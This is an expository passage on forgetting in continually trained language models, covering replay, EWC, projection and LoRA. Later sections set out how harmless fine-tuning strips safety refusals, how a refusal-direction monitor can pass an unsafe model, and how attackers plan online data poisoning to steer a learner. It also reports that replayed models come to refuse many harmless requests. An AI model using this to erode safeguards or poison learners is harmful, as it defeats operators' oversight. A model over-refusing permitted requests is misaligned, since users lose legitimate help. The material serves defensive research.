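Language models can generate their own replay data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot each earlier task. The forgetting disappeared when they froze a copy of the model before each new task and replayed old problems sampled from that copy. They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The model produced passages resembling its original training data when prompted with only the marker that opens a text, and replaying these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge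 tests.

That result used a KL penalty, which only requires the new model to match the old model's word probabilities on the replayed text. The usual training loss instead teaches the model to reproduce the text word for word. When Marek and colleagues replayed text from another developer's training data, the usual loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as well. The KL penalty worked equally well with either kind of text.

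Replay takes storage and extra computation at every step, but it lets a model train at a high learning rate without much forgetting, which saves steps. A KL penalty need not slow learning much. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a weak KL penalty on approximate replay data cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing how well the model learned the new task.

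Replay can't create capacity that a model lacks. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which used nearly all its capacity. The model could then improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two. A small stream learner may face the same trade-off. Replay also protects only what the stored examples cover, and anyone who can tamper with the store can influence what the model retains.

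### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps no old examples. After the old task, the developer saves the weights and works out how important each one is. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual definition of importance: take the slope of the log-probability of the answer with respect to the weight, square it, and average over the old data. During new training, the model minimises

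L(new) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) describes λ as setting the relative importance of the new and old tasks.

In the two-weight example, both importance values are 1. With λ = 1, the total is

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The slope for w₁ is w₁ + (w₁ − 0.5), which is zero at 0.25. The slope for w₂ is zero at 0.5, so training ends at (0.25, 0.5), where A's prediction is 0.75 instead of 1 and B's is 0.25 instead of 0. A stronger penalty doesn't reduce the total error, which is 0.5 whatever λ is. At λ = 9, for example, w₁ ends at 0.45, which leaves A off by 0.05 and B off by 0.45.

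The problem comes from treating each weight separately. Under A's full curvature penalty, ½(Δ₁ + Δ₂)², equal and opposite changes in the two weights incur no penalty, so training can reach (0, 1). The diagonal version discards the entries that link the two weights, so it penalises these harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

Large models use only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix because the full matrix is too big to store. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) explains that computing second derivatives for a large model takes an extremely large amount of computation, whereas the Fisher matrix needs only first derivatives and approaches the true curvature near a minimum of the loss. *Continual Learning* (2020) points out that the number of entries in the full matrix is the square of the number of parameters, while the diagonal has one entry per parameter.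 For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, the diagonal takes 14 gigabytes and the full matrix about 98 exabytes.

One compromise between the two, used in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025), is to keep only the dominant direction of curvature. This would lose nothing in the two-weight example, because all of A's curvature lies along (1, 1).

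The same paper describes EWC as approximate Bayesian updating, which links it to the proof by Sanati and colleagues that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget. The approximation puts a bell-shaped curve around the old weights, so it is most reliable for small updates. The original form of EWC also saves a set of weights and importance values for every earlier task, according to *Continual Learning with Fully Probabilistic Models* (2021). The developer has to compute the importance values when a task ends, or later from stored data. But tasks in a continuous stream may have no clear end, and a developer who has stored the old data could replay it instead.

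### Gradient projection

This method changes the direction of each step. The developer first finds the directions in weight space that matter most to the old behaviour, and collects them as the columns of a matrix V, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others. At every step, the system computes the new task's gradient g and removes the part that lies along the protected directions:

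g(projected) = g − VVᵀg

In the two-weight example, the only protected direction is (1, 1), scaled to length 1. B's first gradient is (0.5, 0), of which (0.25, 0.25) lies along that direction. Removing it leaves (0.25, −0.25). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.475, 0.525), and later steps continue along the same line to (0, 1), with A's prediction staying at 1 throughout.

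Projection reduces plasticity, because each behaviour a developer protects leaves fewer directions in which the model can learn. If B's gradient had pointed entirely along (1, 1), the projection would have removed all of it and the model would have learned nothing. In a real network, the important directions also shift as the weights change, so the developer has to keep recomputing them.

### Distillation from the earlier model

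The developer can keep a frozen copy of the earlier model, run both versions on chosen inputs, and penalise differences between their outputs. The penalty may be a KL divergence or the squared difference between logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The developer doesn't need correct answers for these inputs.

Distillation also copies the earlier model's mistakes. If the old model had predicted 0.8 for A instead of 1, distillation would hold the prediction near 0.8. The result also depends on which inputs are used. Distilling on B's input pulls w₁ back towards 0.5 but has no effect on w₂, so training ends at the same poor compromise as diagonal EWC. Running the frozen copy adds computation at each step, unless the developer stores its outputs in advance.

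A newer variant doesn't need an earlier model's answers. In self-distillation fine-tuning, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, the model writes its own answer to a question. A slowly updated copy of the model, which can also see an expert's answer, acts as the teacher. At each word, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This allows outside answers to be used for a form of on-policy training. On the bar exam questions, the method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, both better than the best supervised run. On chemistry questions and tool use, well-tuned supervised training did about as well, and self-distillation also caused severe forgetting at high learning rates.

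### Separate parameters for each task

The most direct protection is to leave the old parameters unchanged. The developer freezes the shared model, trains a small set of extra parameters for each task, and uses the matching set for each input. A common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 16, and A is 16 by 4,096, then B and A together have 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of W's 16.8 million.

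In the two-weight example, the system keeps (0.5, 0.5) and adds (−0.5, 0) only for task B. It then gets both tasks exactly right, but it has to recognise which task an input belongs to. The separate inspection models that Chae and colleagues tested had the same difficulty. The number of separate sets of weights also grows with the number of tasks, and learning one task can't improve performance on another.

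The protection disappears if the developer merges the additions into the shared model, since adding (−0.5, 0) permanently gives (0, 0.5) again. Many LoRA studies train or merge in this way, so using LoRA doesn't by itself protect old abilities. In one test by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. A hybrid called O-LoRA trains each new addition in directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

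### Harmless updates can remove safety training

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's limits. It changes the same weights as all the model's other learning. Barez writes in his Oxford AIGI article that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights", so a model that keeps learning could gradually overwrite its refusals.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages three tests: refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, and lack of social bias. It fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the medical data, to 61.5 after the legal data and to 43.6 after the code. Over the same sequence, the general knowledge score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. The safety score of a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct,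 fell from 88.7 to 39.2. When they fine-tuned Llama further on finance and science, its safety score fell to 24.9.

A developer who checked only general knowledge would have noticed almost no change. But the type of test may explain part of the contrast. The knowledge test is multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores stay fairly stable under fine-tuning while scores on written answers drop, including answers to harmful prompts. A written test of knowledge might have shown a larger loss.

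Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the rest in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After training on 100 harmless examples, some models went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering up to 85.7% of them, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. The researchers argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to route harmful content to a refusal, and that this routing depends on a few directions in the last layers. After the 100 examples, the sharpest curvature for refusals in the final layer had grown 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the science test, so small weight changes there can disturb refusals far more than knowledge.

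Much of this loss is spurious forgetting, because the model still recognised the harmful requests. Its internal signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the number of harmful answers without any retraining.

Harmless data doesn't always do this much damage. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions changed a harm score only from 1.01 to 1.00. When the researchers reworded the instructions so that the model tended to refuse them, but kept the same harmless answers, fine-tuning raised the score to 2.03. Training on such pairs teaches the model to override its first reaction. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a milder case, in which training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about wealth management lowered its scores on two safety tests by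 3.6 and 7.7 points. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics also weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. An operator therefore can't assume that harmless data is safe, or that it will ruin the model.

### How well the methods protect refusals

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested several protective methods on the medical, legal and code sequence. The task score in the table combines performance on the three new subjects.

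| Training method | Safety | New tasks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| LoRA with no protection | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| Safe LoRA (projects the finished update) | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeGrad (projects each gradient) | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
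| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

EWC and O-LoRA, which aim to preserve earlier tasks in general, recovered little. The methods aimed at safety did better. SafeAnchor combines three of the approaches above. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions that matter most for refusals, about eight per layer, and projects new gradients away from them. It also applies a KL penalty on safety-related inputs. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and replays safety data if the refusal rate drops by more than 5%.

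Projection accounted for most of the safety benefit, bringing the score to 82.4 before the researchers added the penalty and the replay. When they stopped recomputing the protected directions between subjects, the full method's score fell to 80.1, which suggests that the directions shift. Projection made each training step about 18% slower. Even with the full method, safety fell by about two points per subject, to 81.6 after five. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that a longer sequence of subjects could eventually use up the unprotected directions. All the methods used the same learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety a lower rate alone would have preserved.

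The ranking changes in other experiments. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
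|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random choice of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Examples with medium-sized gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

EWC halved one model's harmful answers but hardly helped another model. On a second, broader set of harmful requests, Llama answered slightly more with EWC than without (31.0% against 27.8%). O-LoRA, which had been nearly useless in the SafeAnchor experiment, did well here, although on Qwen2.5 it also learned the new tasks less well. The two experiments used different models, tasks, learning rates and amounts of training, so either result may be specific to its setting. Their scores aren't comparable either. An average of 91.4 over three tests requires a truthfulness score of at least 74.2. Bach and colleagues report only about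 38 to 43 on a truthfulness test of the same name, so the scoring probably differs.

The last row shows their own method, which needs no safety data. It measures the size of the gradient each training example would produce and keeps roughly the fifth of examples closest to the median. Training on examples with large gradients moved the models back towards their state before safety training. These examples often have very short answers, unlike the long ones the model normally gives. Selecting examples this way adds 51% to the computation. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that selecting examples made little difference, but they sorted them by whether their gradients conflicted with safety, not by gradient size.

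### Replay against distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two things that replay can do. It can train the model on supplied answers, or it can keep the model's outputs close to what they were. Their loss has a term for each:

L = L(task) + β × L(supplied answers) + α × (mean squared difference in logits)

Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gave four versions: replay alone, distillation alone, both, or neither. Every version with replay or distillation used the same 500 stored prompts alongside 5,000 examples of each new task. The stored prompts were 350 harmful ones with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers.

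The new tasks were writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. After training without protection in each of the six possible orders, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered more harmful requests than before. On average, Mistral's rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions first raised its rate to only 10.4%, but sequences that ended with them averaged 47.7%. Testing each update on its own would therefore have underestimated the risk.

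The next table compares the four versions over three of the orders. The harmless requests are difficult ones that sound dangerous.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
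| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Unprotected training made both models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Replay made them refuse more than they originally had, because the stored refusals came from an outside dataset and were stricter than Mistral's own behaviour. With replay, Mistral refused almost all harmful requests, but it also refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless ones. Llama already refused most of those, so the increase is clearer on an easier test, where its refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral stayed unsafe and Llama stayed overcautious.

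Scores on the new tasks were similar in all four versions, so they did not indicate how many harmless requests a model would refuse. A store with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered Mistral's refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points but raised its harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. Safe LoRA had a similar trade-off on Llama, cutting harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raising refusals of difficult harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. SafeAnchor's safety score of 85.2 does not account for such refusals, so SafeAnchor could have the same problem.

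Surprisingly, 500 stored prompts almost eliminated harmful answers here, while a similar share of safety data did much less in the SafeAnchor experiment. The two groups used different safety data. The SafeAnchor score also includes truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples may not improve.

### An intact refusal direction

Barez suggests checking a changing model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. One candidate for such checks is the refusal direction, which researchers find by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters nearly eliminated their refusals of harmful requests.

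Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction through their training sequences, using a similarity score that is 1 when the direction hasn't changed. After distillation, Mistral's score was 0.976, yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. After replay, the score was 0.718 and the model answered 1.0%. Without protection, the score was 0.737 and the model answered 69.6%. An operator who relied on this score to detect unsafe models would have approved the distilled model and couldn't have told the replay model from the unprotected one.

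Refusals can also stop depending on the direction. In Llama, removing it eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after replay, so the refusals after replay had come to depend on something else. The researchers examined only one layer per model and tested the removal on 60 prompts. A fuller map of how a model refuses might make a better monitor. For now, this measurement can't replace testing how the model answers both harmful and harmless requests.

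### What small models can show about large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They show that harmless updates can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and that a method can preserve performance on old tasks without preserving safety. They are weaker evidence of how fast a larger model would lose its safety training, or of which method would protect it best, since the ranking of methods varies even among models of similar size.

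The evidence on model size is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off in models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Joshi and colleagues repeated their main findings at 14 billion. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less when they have spare capacity, though replay made more difference than size. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay*, forgetting under ordinary LoRA grew with model size, even when measured as a share of the starting score. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite work by Ji and colleagues in which larger models reverted more strongly to their behaviour from before safety training.

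Comparisons across model sizes can also mislead. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) points out that under a fixed training budget a larger model sees less new data, so it may forget less only because it has learned less. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), most studies of safety and scale cover two to five sizes or mix different model families, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. It cites one family of vision models in which, between 7 and 72 billion parameters, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% but a form of sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

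In a larger test, described in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, to use a computer terminal, speak Welsh and follow British customs. About 22% of the training examples came from the original model's outputs. The model's mathematics score rose from 93.56% to 94.01%. Its completion rate on harmful tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with its reasoning mode off, and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on.

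So a large model can learn new skills without a measurable loss of safety. It is unclear how much replay contributed, because Drayson compared training with and without it only on a 4-billion-parameter model. In that model, replay restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions but none of the lost mathematical ability. The large run also used a low learning rate and a single pass through the data, which may have been enough to preserve safety without replay. The original large model already completed most of the harmful tasks with reasoning off, so it had fewer refusals to lose than a more cautious model.

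Another option at this scale is to keep the safety behaviour outside the model that changes, much as Barez proposes separating stable components from those that learn. *ALIGNBEAM* mixes a small safety-trained model's word scores into those of a larger model as the larger model writes. With a 3-billion-parameter helper, Llama-3.1-70B refused 87.3% of one set of harmful requests, up from 16.4%. That experiment added refusals to a model that had few, and didn't follow a model through a series of updates. None of these studies took a model larger than 14 billion parameters through the same updates with and without protection.

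## How an attacker steers a learner through its data stream

The harmless data in the experiments above weakened refusals by accident, but an attacker who can influence a system's incoming data can aim for a particular change and keep adjusting the data until it happens. In online poisoning, the attacker alters or adds examples in the stream a deployed model learns from, so that the model's updates move its parameters where the attacker wants them.

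Malware detection shows how online poisoning differs from other attacks. A malware writer can alter a file until a fixed detector misses it, but this doesn't change how the detector treats other files. The writer could instead poison a fixed dataset by slipping mislabelled files into it before the developer trains a detector on it, but would have to choose all the files without seeing their effect. In online poisoning, the writer submits files to a detector that is still learning while in use, sees how it now responds, and chooses the next files accordingly.

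Attackers can also plant instructions in a language model's prompt. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes attacks that manipulate a model's reasoning through doctored prompts or worked examples. These attacks don't change the model's weights, so the attacker has to intervene each time. Researchers use "test-time poisoning" for these attacks and also for attacks on models that update their weights as they process inputs. Only attacks on the weights count as online poisoning here.

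### What attackers know, control and want

An attacker may know a model's current weights, only the weights it had at release, or just the answers it gives. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) consider it realistic to assume that the attacker knows the release weights, because many systems start from a public model and then update on the operator's servers. The attacker may also have seen past data. Attackers normally can't see future data, but researchers study "clairvoyant" attackers who can, to find the most an attack could achieve.

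Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can change only the labels (the answers a learner trains on), such as the technician's wear measurements. Others can change the inputs, such as the sensor readings or the submitted files. Few control the whole stream. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) assume that each incoming example has a small fixed chance of coming from the attacker, as when a few of a system's many users are malicious.

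An attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy, push it towards a particular set of weights, or change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. The attacker can also try to erase an old ability or plant a backdoor. The goal may also involve timing, such as making the system fail on a particular day or work badly all year.

### Why a stream changes the problem

Suppose the tool-wear model has settled at θ = 0.15, which correctly predicts 0.30 mm of wear after 2 hours. An attacker wants θ = 0.10, so that the factory keeps using worn tools. With the learning rate used earlier, a measurement of y mm on a 2-hour tool changes θ to 0.6θ + 0.2y. A single false measurement of 0.05 mm therefore moves θ to 0.10.

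If the next measurements are true, θ rises back to 0.12, then 0.132, then 0.139. To hold it at 0.10, the attacker has to report 0.20 mm for every later tool. Each of these reports is 0.10 mm too low, compared with 0.25 mm for the first false measurement.

Suppose one true measurement gets through and θ rises to 0.12. An attacker who is watching the model reports 0.14 mm next, which brings θ back to 0.10. An attacker who prepared all the false measurements in advance would report 0.20 mm, which would bring θ only to 0.112. Bose and colleagues call the first kind of attacker dynamic and the second static.

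A stream lets the attacker adjust the attack over time, but it also gives the learner true data that undo the attack. The attacker doesn't know which tools will come next, and a long run of 5-hour tools would require different false measurements. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes continual learners as more resistant to traditional poisoning and leaves gradual attacks over many updates to future research.

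### Which examples to alter

In the early paper *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied an attacker who sees the whole stream in advance, knows the learning algorithm and may alter at most K examples. Every altered example has to stay within fixed limits, so the attacker can't use absurdly large values. The attacker works out how a small change to each example would affect all the later updates, then repeatedly adjusts the examples in the most damaging direction.

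The experiments tested two attacker goals. In the semi-online setting, only the final model matters, as when a developer trains on a stream and then freezes the result. In the fully online setting, people use every version of the model, so the attacker wants high error throughout. The learners were linear classifiers trained on streams of 400 examples. The data included handwritten digits, pictures of shoes and spam emails.

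The best position for an altered example depended on the learning rate. With a constant rate, later examples partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones, so an attacker targeting only the final model mostly altered examples near the end. An attacker targeting the whole run often altered examples near the beginning, where a change affects more versions of the model. When the rate fell in proportion to 1/t, the hundredth step was a hundredth the size of the first, and attackers altered early examples for either goal.

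The best order-aware attacks did more damage than simple label flipping or attacks designed for a fixed dataset. Learners whose learning rates fell quickly were the most vulnerable, because their models depended heavily on a few early examples. The semi-online setting was easier to attack than the fully online one. This suggests that a system in continuous use is somewhat harder to poison than a model trained on a stream and then frozen, at least when the attacker can make only a fixed number of changes.

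### Steering as a control problem

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker knows future data. The attacker knows the update rule, the starting weights and all the data so far, but not the next example or the probability distribution that examples come from. At each step, an example zₜ arrives and the attacker replaces it with aₜ before the learner receives it.

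This is a control problem, much like steering a ship in unpredictable winds. The learner's weights and the newest example describe the current state, and the altered example is the action. The attacker tries to minimise

Σ γᵗ × [λ × miss(θₜ) + change(zₜ, aₜ)]

where "miss" measures how far the learner is from what the attacker wants, and "change" measures how much the attacker altered the example. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the alterations. The discount γ makes later costs count for less. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of the same cost today.

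The attacker can't minimise this sum exactly without knowing the future data, but it can estimate the distribution from past data, simulate a possible future and plan a series of alterations. It then carries out only the first alteration, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control and use it in cars, aircraft and oil refineries. Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning on simulated streams, a method that doesn't require a formula for the learner's update rule.

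The first test used a learner that tracks the centres of two clusters, whose true positions are −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them outwards to −3 and +3. The table shows the attacker's total cost over 500 steps.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises only the current step's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
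| Planning ahead | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The attackers that planned ahead achieved over 99% of the clairvoyant attacker's improvement, even though they could not see future data. The greedy attacker achieved about 11%. It made only slight changes because a large change brings an immediate penalty, while one altered example barely moves the learner. The planners made large changes early to bring the learner close to the target, then small ones to keep it there, as the attacker did in the tool-wear example.

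On ten more streams of real data, the greedy attacker again did little better than no attack. The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven streams where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, where the computing budget allowed only 20 steps, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning did better than the planner. This training took up to 24 hours on a 12-core processor for streams of 300 examples, so the method required a lot of computation for a 2019 attacker, even against very small models.

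Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by estimating the distribution. If the estimate differs from the truth by ε in total probability, the extra cost is at most

γ × M × ε / (1 − γ)²

where M is the largest possible cost of one step. With γ = 0.99, this is 9,900 × M × ε. But the total cost can never exceed 100 × M, so the limit rules something out only when ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the proof that realistic attackers can do well.

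### A teacher, a student and an attacker

These experiments leave open how strong an attack has to be before it succeeds. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, answer this exactly for a simple learner. A teacher is a function that gives the correct label for every input, and stands for the real world. The student is the online learner, which has already learned to match the teacher when the attack begins. The attacker wants the student to match a third function, the target, and alters only the labels:

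altered label = (1 − a) × teacher's label + a × target's label

At a = 0 the label is correct, and at a = 1 it is the one the target would give. The attacker incurs a penalty of ½Ca² for altering labels, and a penalty for failing to move the student equal to half the squared difference between the student's outputs and the target's. Both penalties are measured in units of the average squared difference between teacher and target. The perturbation cost C sets how heavily altering labels is penalized, so a low C means a strong attack. At C = 1, changing every label to the target's incurs the same penalty as leaving the student completely unmoved.

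The result for very large batches follows from a short calculation. If the attacker keeps a constant, the student learns the altered labels and settles a fraction a of the way from teacher to target. The long-run cost is then proportional to

(1 − a)² + Ca²

which is smallest at a = 1/(C + 1). This is also how far the student moves. At C = 3 it goes a quarter of the way, and at C = 1 it goes half the way.

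Suppose the target inverts every label, so the attacker wants −1 wherever the right answer is 1. The student classifies by the sign of its output.

| Cost C | Fraction of the way to the target | Student's output where the teacher's is 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0% |

As C falls past 1, accuracy drops from perfect to zero, although the weights hardly change. An operator who tracked only accuracy would see no damage until the collapse. Tracking the size of the outputs would give plenty of warning, because they shrink steadily from 1 towards 0.

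The student collapses at C = 1 because, in this limit, it reproduces the labels it receives, and the altered labels are all zero at that point. With yes-or-no labels, the nearest equivalent is flipping half of them at random. An attacker who alters every label in the same way therefore has to destroy all the information in the labels before the student fails.

### Small batches help the attacker

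An attacker facing small batches can do better. Margiotta and colleagues studied a greedy attacker who looks just one step ahead, and found that the student's average position settles at a fraction

1 / (1 + C × P/(P + 2))

of the way to the target, where P is the batch size. The table gives the results at C = 1.

| Batch size | Average shift a in the labels | Fraction of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
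| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With batches of one, the attacker alters the labels half as much as in the large-batch limit and moves the student further. Some examples move the weights more than others, and an attacker who sees them one at a time can alter the most influential ones the most. In a larger batch, the attacker applies the same shift, a, to every example. With batches of one, the average student reaches the halfway point at C = 3 instead of C = 1, when the labels have shifted by only about a sixth on average. Small batches also make the student's weights fluctuate, so its average accuracy falls gradually instead of abruptly.

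Larger batches don't protect the student if the attacker can choose a separate shift for every label. At any batch size, the student then goes 1/(1 + C/3) of the way, which is again 0.75 at C = 1.

Controlling only part of the stream limits the attacker much more. If the attacker can alter a share ρ of each large batch, the student moves about 1/(1 + C/ρ) of the way to the target. At C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that is 9%. If altered labels can't go beyond the target's, applying the same shift to a random tenth of the labels moves the student at most a tenth of the way.

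An attacker who can choose which examples to alter needs to alter far fewer of them. In the same linear model, the eighth of examples with the largest correct outputs has half of the total influence on the weights, so inverting only those labels would bring the student to the halfway point.

Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker came close to the clairvoyant one, whereas Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker failed, because the two groups define "greedy" differently. Zhang and colleagues' attacker considers only the current step's cost. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker also considers where the student will be after the next update, and multiplies that term by a large factor to reflect how long a change in the student's weights lasts. In their simulations of linear students, the factor derived from the theory is 50. An attacker therefore doesn't need to plan elaborately if it values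 lasting changes correctly.

### Tests on images, and the assumptions behind the formula

The formulas assume that the teacher, student and target are all linear functions of the same form. They also assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed normal distribution, and that the student sees each batch only once and has no defences. The attacker is assumed to know the student's weights, to be able to shift labels by any amount, and to care about the long run. Most deployed systems break several of these assumptions. For example, systems usually learn online because their data keep changing, which conflicts with the assumption of a fixed distribution.

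Margiotta and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on real images. A logistic regression and a small neural network learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Two larger networks, which updated only their last layer, learned to tell cats from dogs. Accuracy fell suddenly in all four models once C passed a critical value, and small batches helped the attacker. The drop occurred at about C = 1 for the logistic regression, as the linear theory predicts.

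These tests relaxed the assumptions about linearity and the inputs, but the attacker still controlled every label. The labels were also graded scores from a trained network, which an attacker can shift by any amount. Each averaged result came from streams of 100,000 batches, and many factories would notice a problem much sooner than that.

### How common a sudden collapse is

More recent experiments show both sudden and gradual damage. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped random labels in a stream of network traffic from connected household devices. Five learners built from decision trees had to separate attacks from normal traffic.

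| Learner | Accuracy, clean labels | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |

The first two learners have exactly the precision scores a model would get by always giving the most common answer, which could explain why they look robust when 40% of labels are flipped. Such a model has learned nothing that the flipped labels could damage, and it changes its answer only when flipping makes the other label more common.

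The last two rows are more worrying because those learners collapsed when 40% of the labels were flipped at random. In the linear model, the same attack would shrink the student's outputs to a fifth of their size but leave every answer correct. So the linear model's threshold is not a safe limit for other learners, and two systems with similar accuracy on clean data can perform very differently under the same attack. More poison does not always do more damage. When Nwokoye and colleagues added noise to the inputs instead of flipping labels, leveraging bagging fell to 60.7% with 40% of examples affected but scored 94.2% with all of them affected.

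A small intrusion detector in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) behaved more like the linear model. At lower rates of false labels, any change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, but at higher rates accuracy changed abruptly. As the attacker labelled more attacks as harmless, the detector let real attacks through but also raised fewer false alarms, which an operator could mistake for an improvement.

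Poisoning can also take effect suddenly when the dataset is fixed. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on two image datasets went from weak to successful with a small increase in poison, at around 0.2% of the data. This is far below the thresholds for random label flipping, because an attack carefully designed to change particular behaviour doesn't have to overturn everything the model has learned.

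Poisoned data can damage a language model gradually. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing a known share of corrupted material. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting clean text, increased smoothly as a power of the poisoned share, with no threshold. The power changed with model size and training time. The paper also proves that when the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum, a small poisoned share moves the weights in proportion to its size, and the damage grows with its square. The trained models didn't follow this square law.

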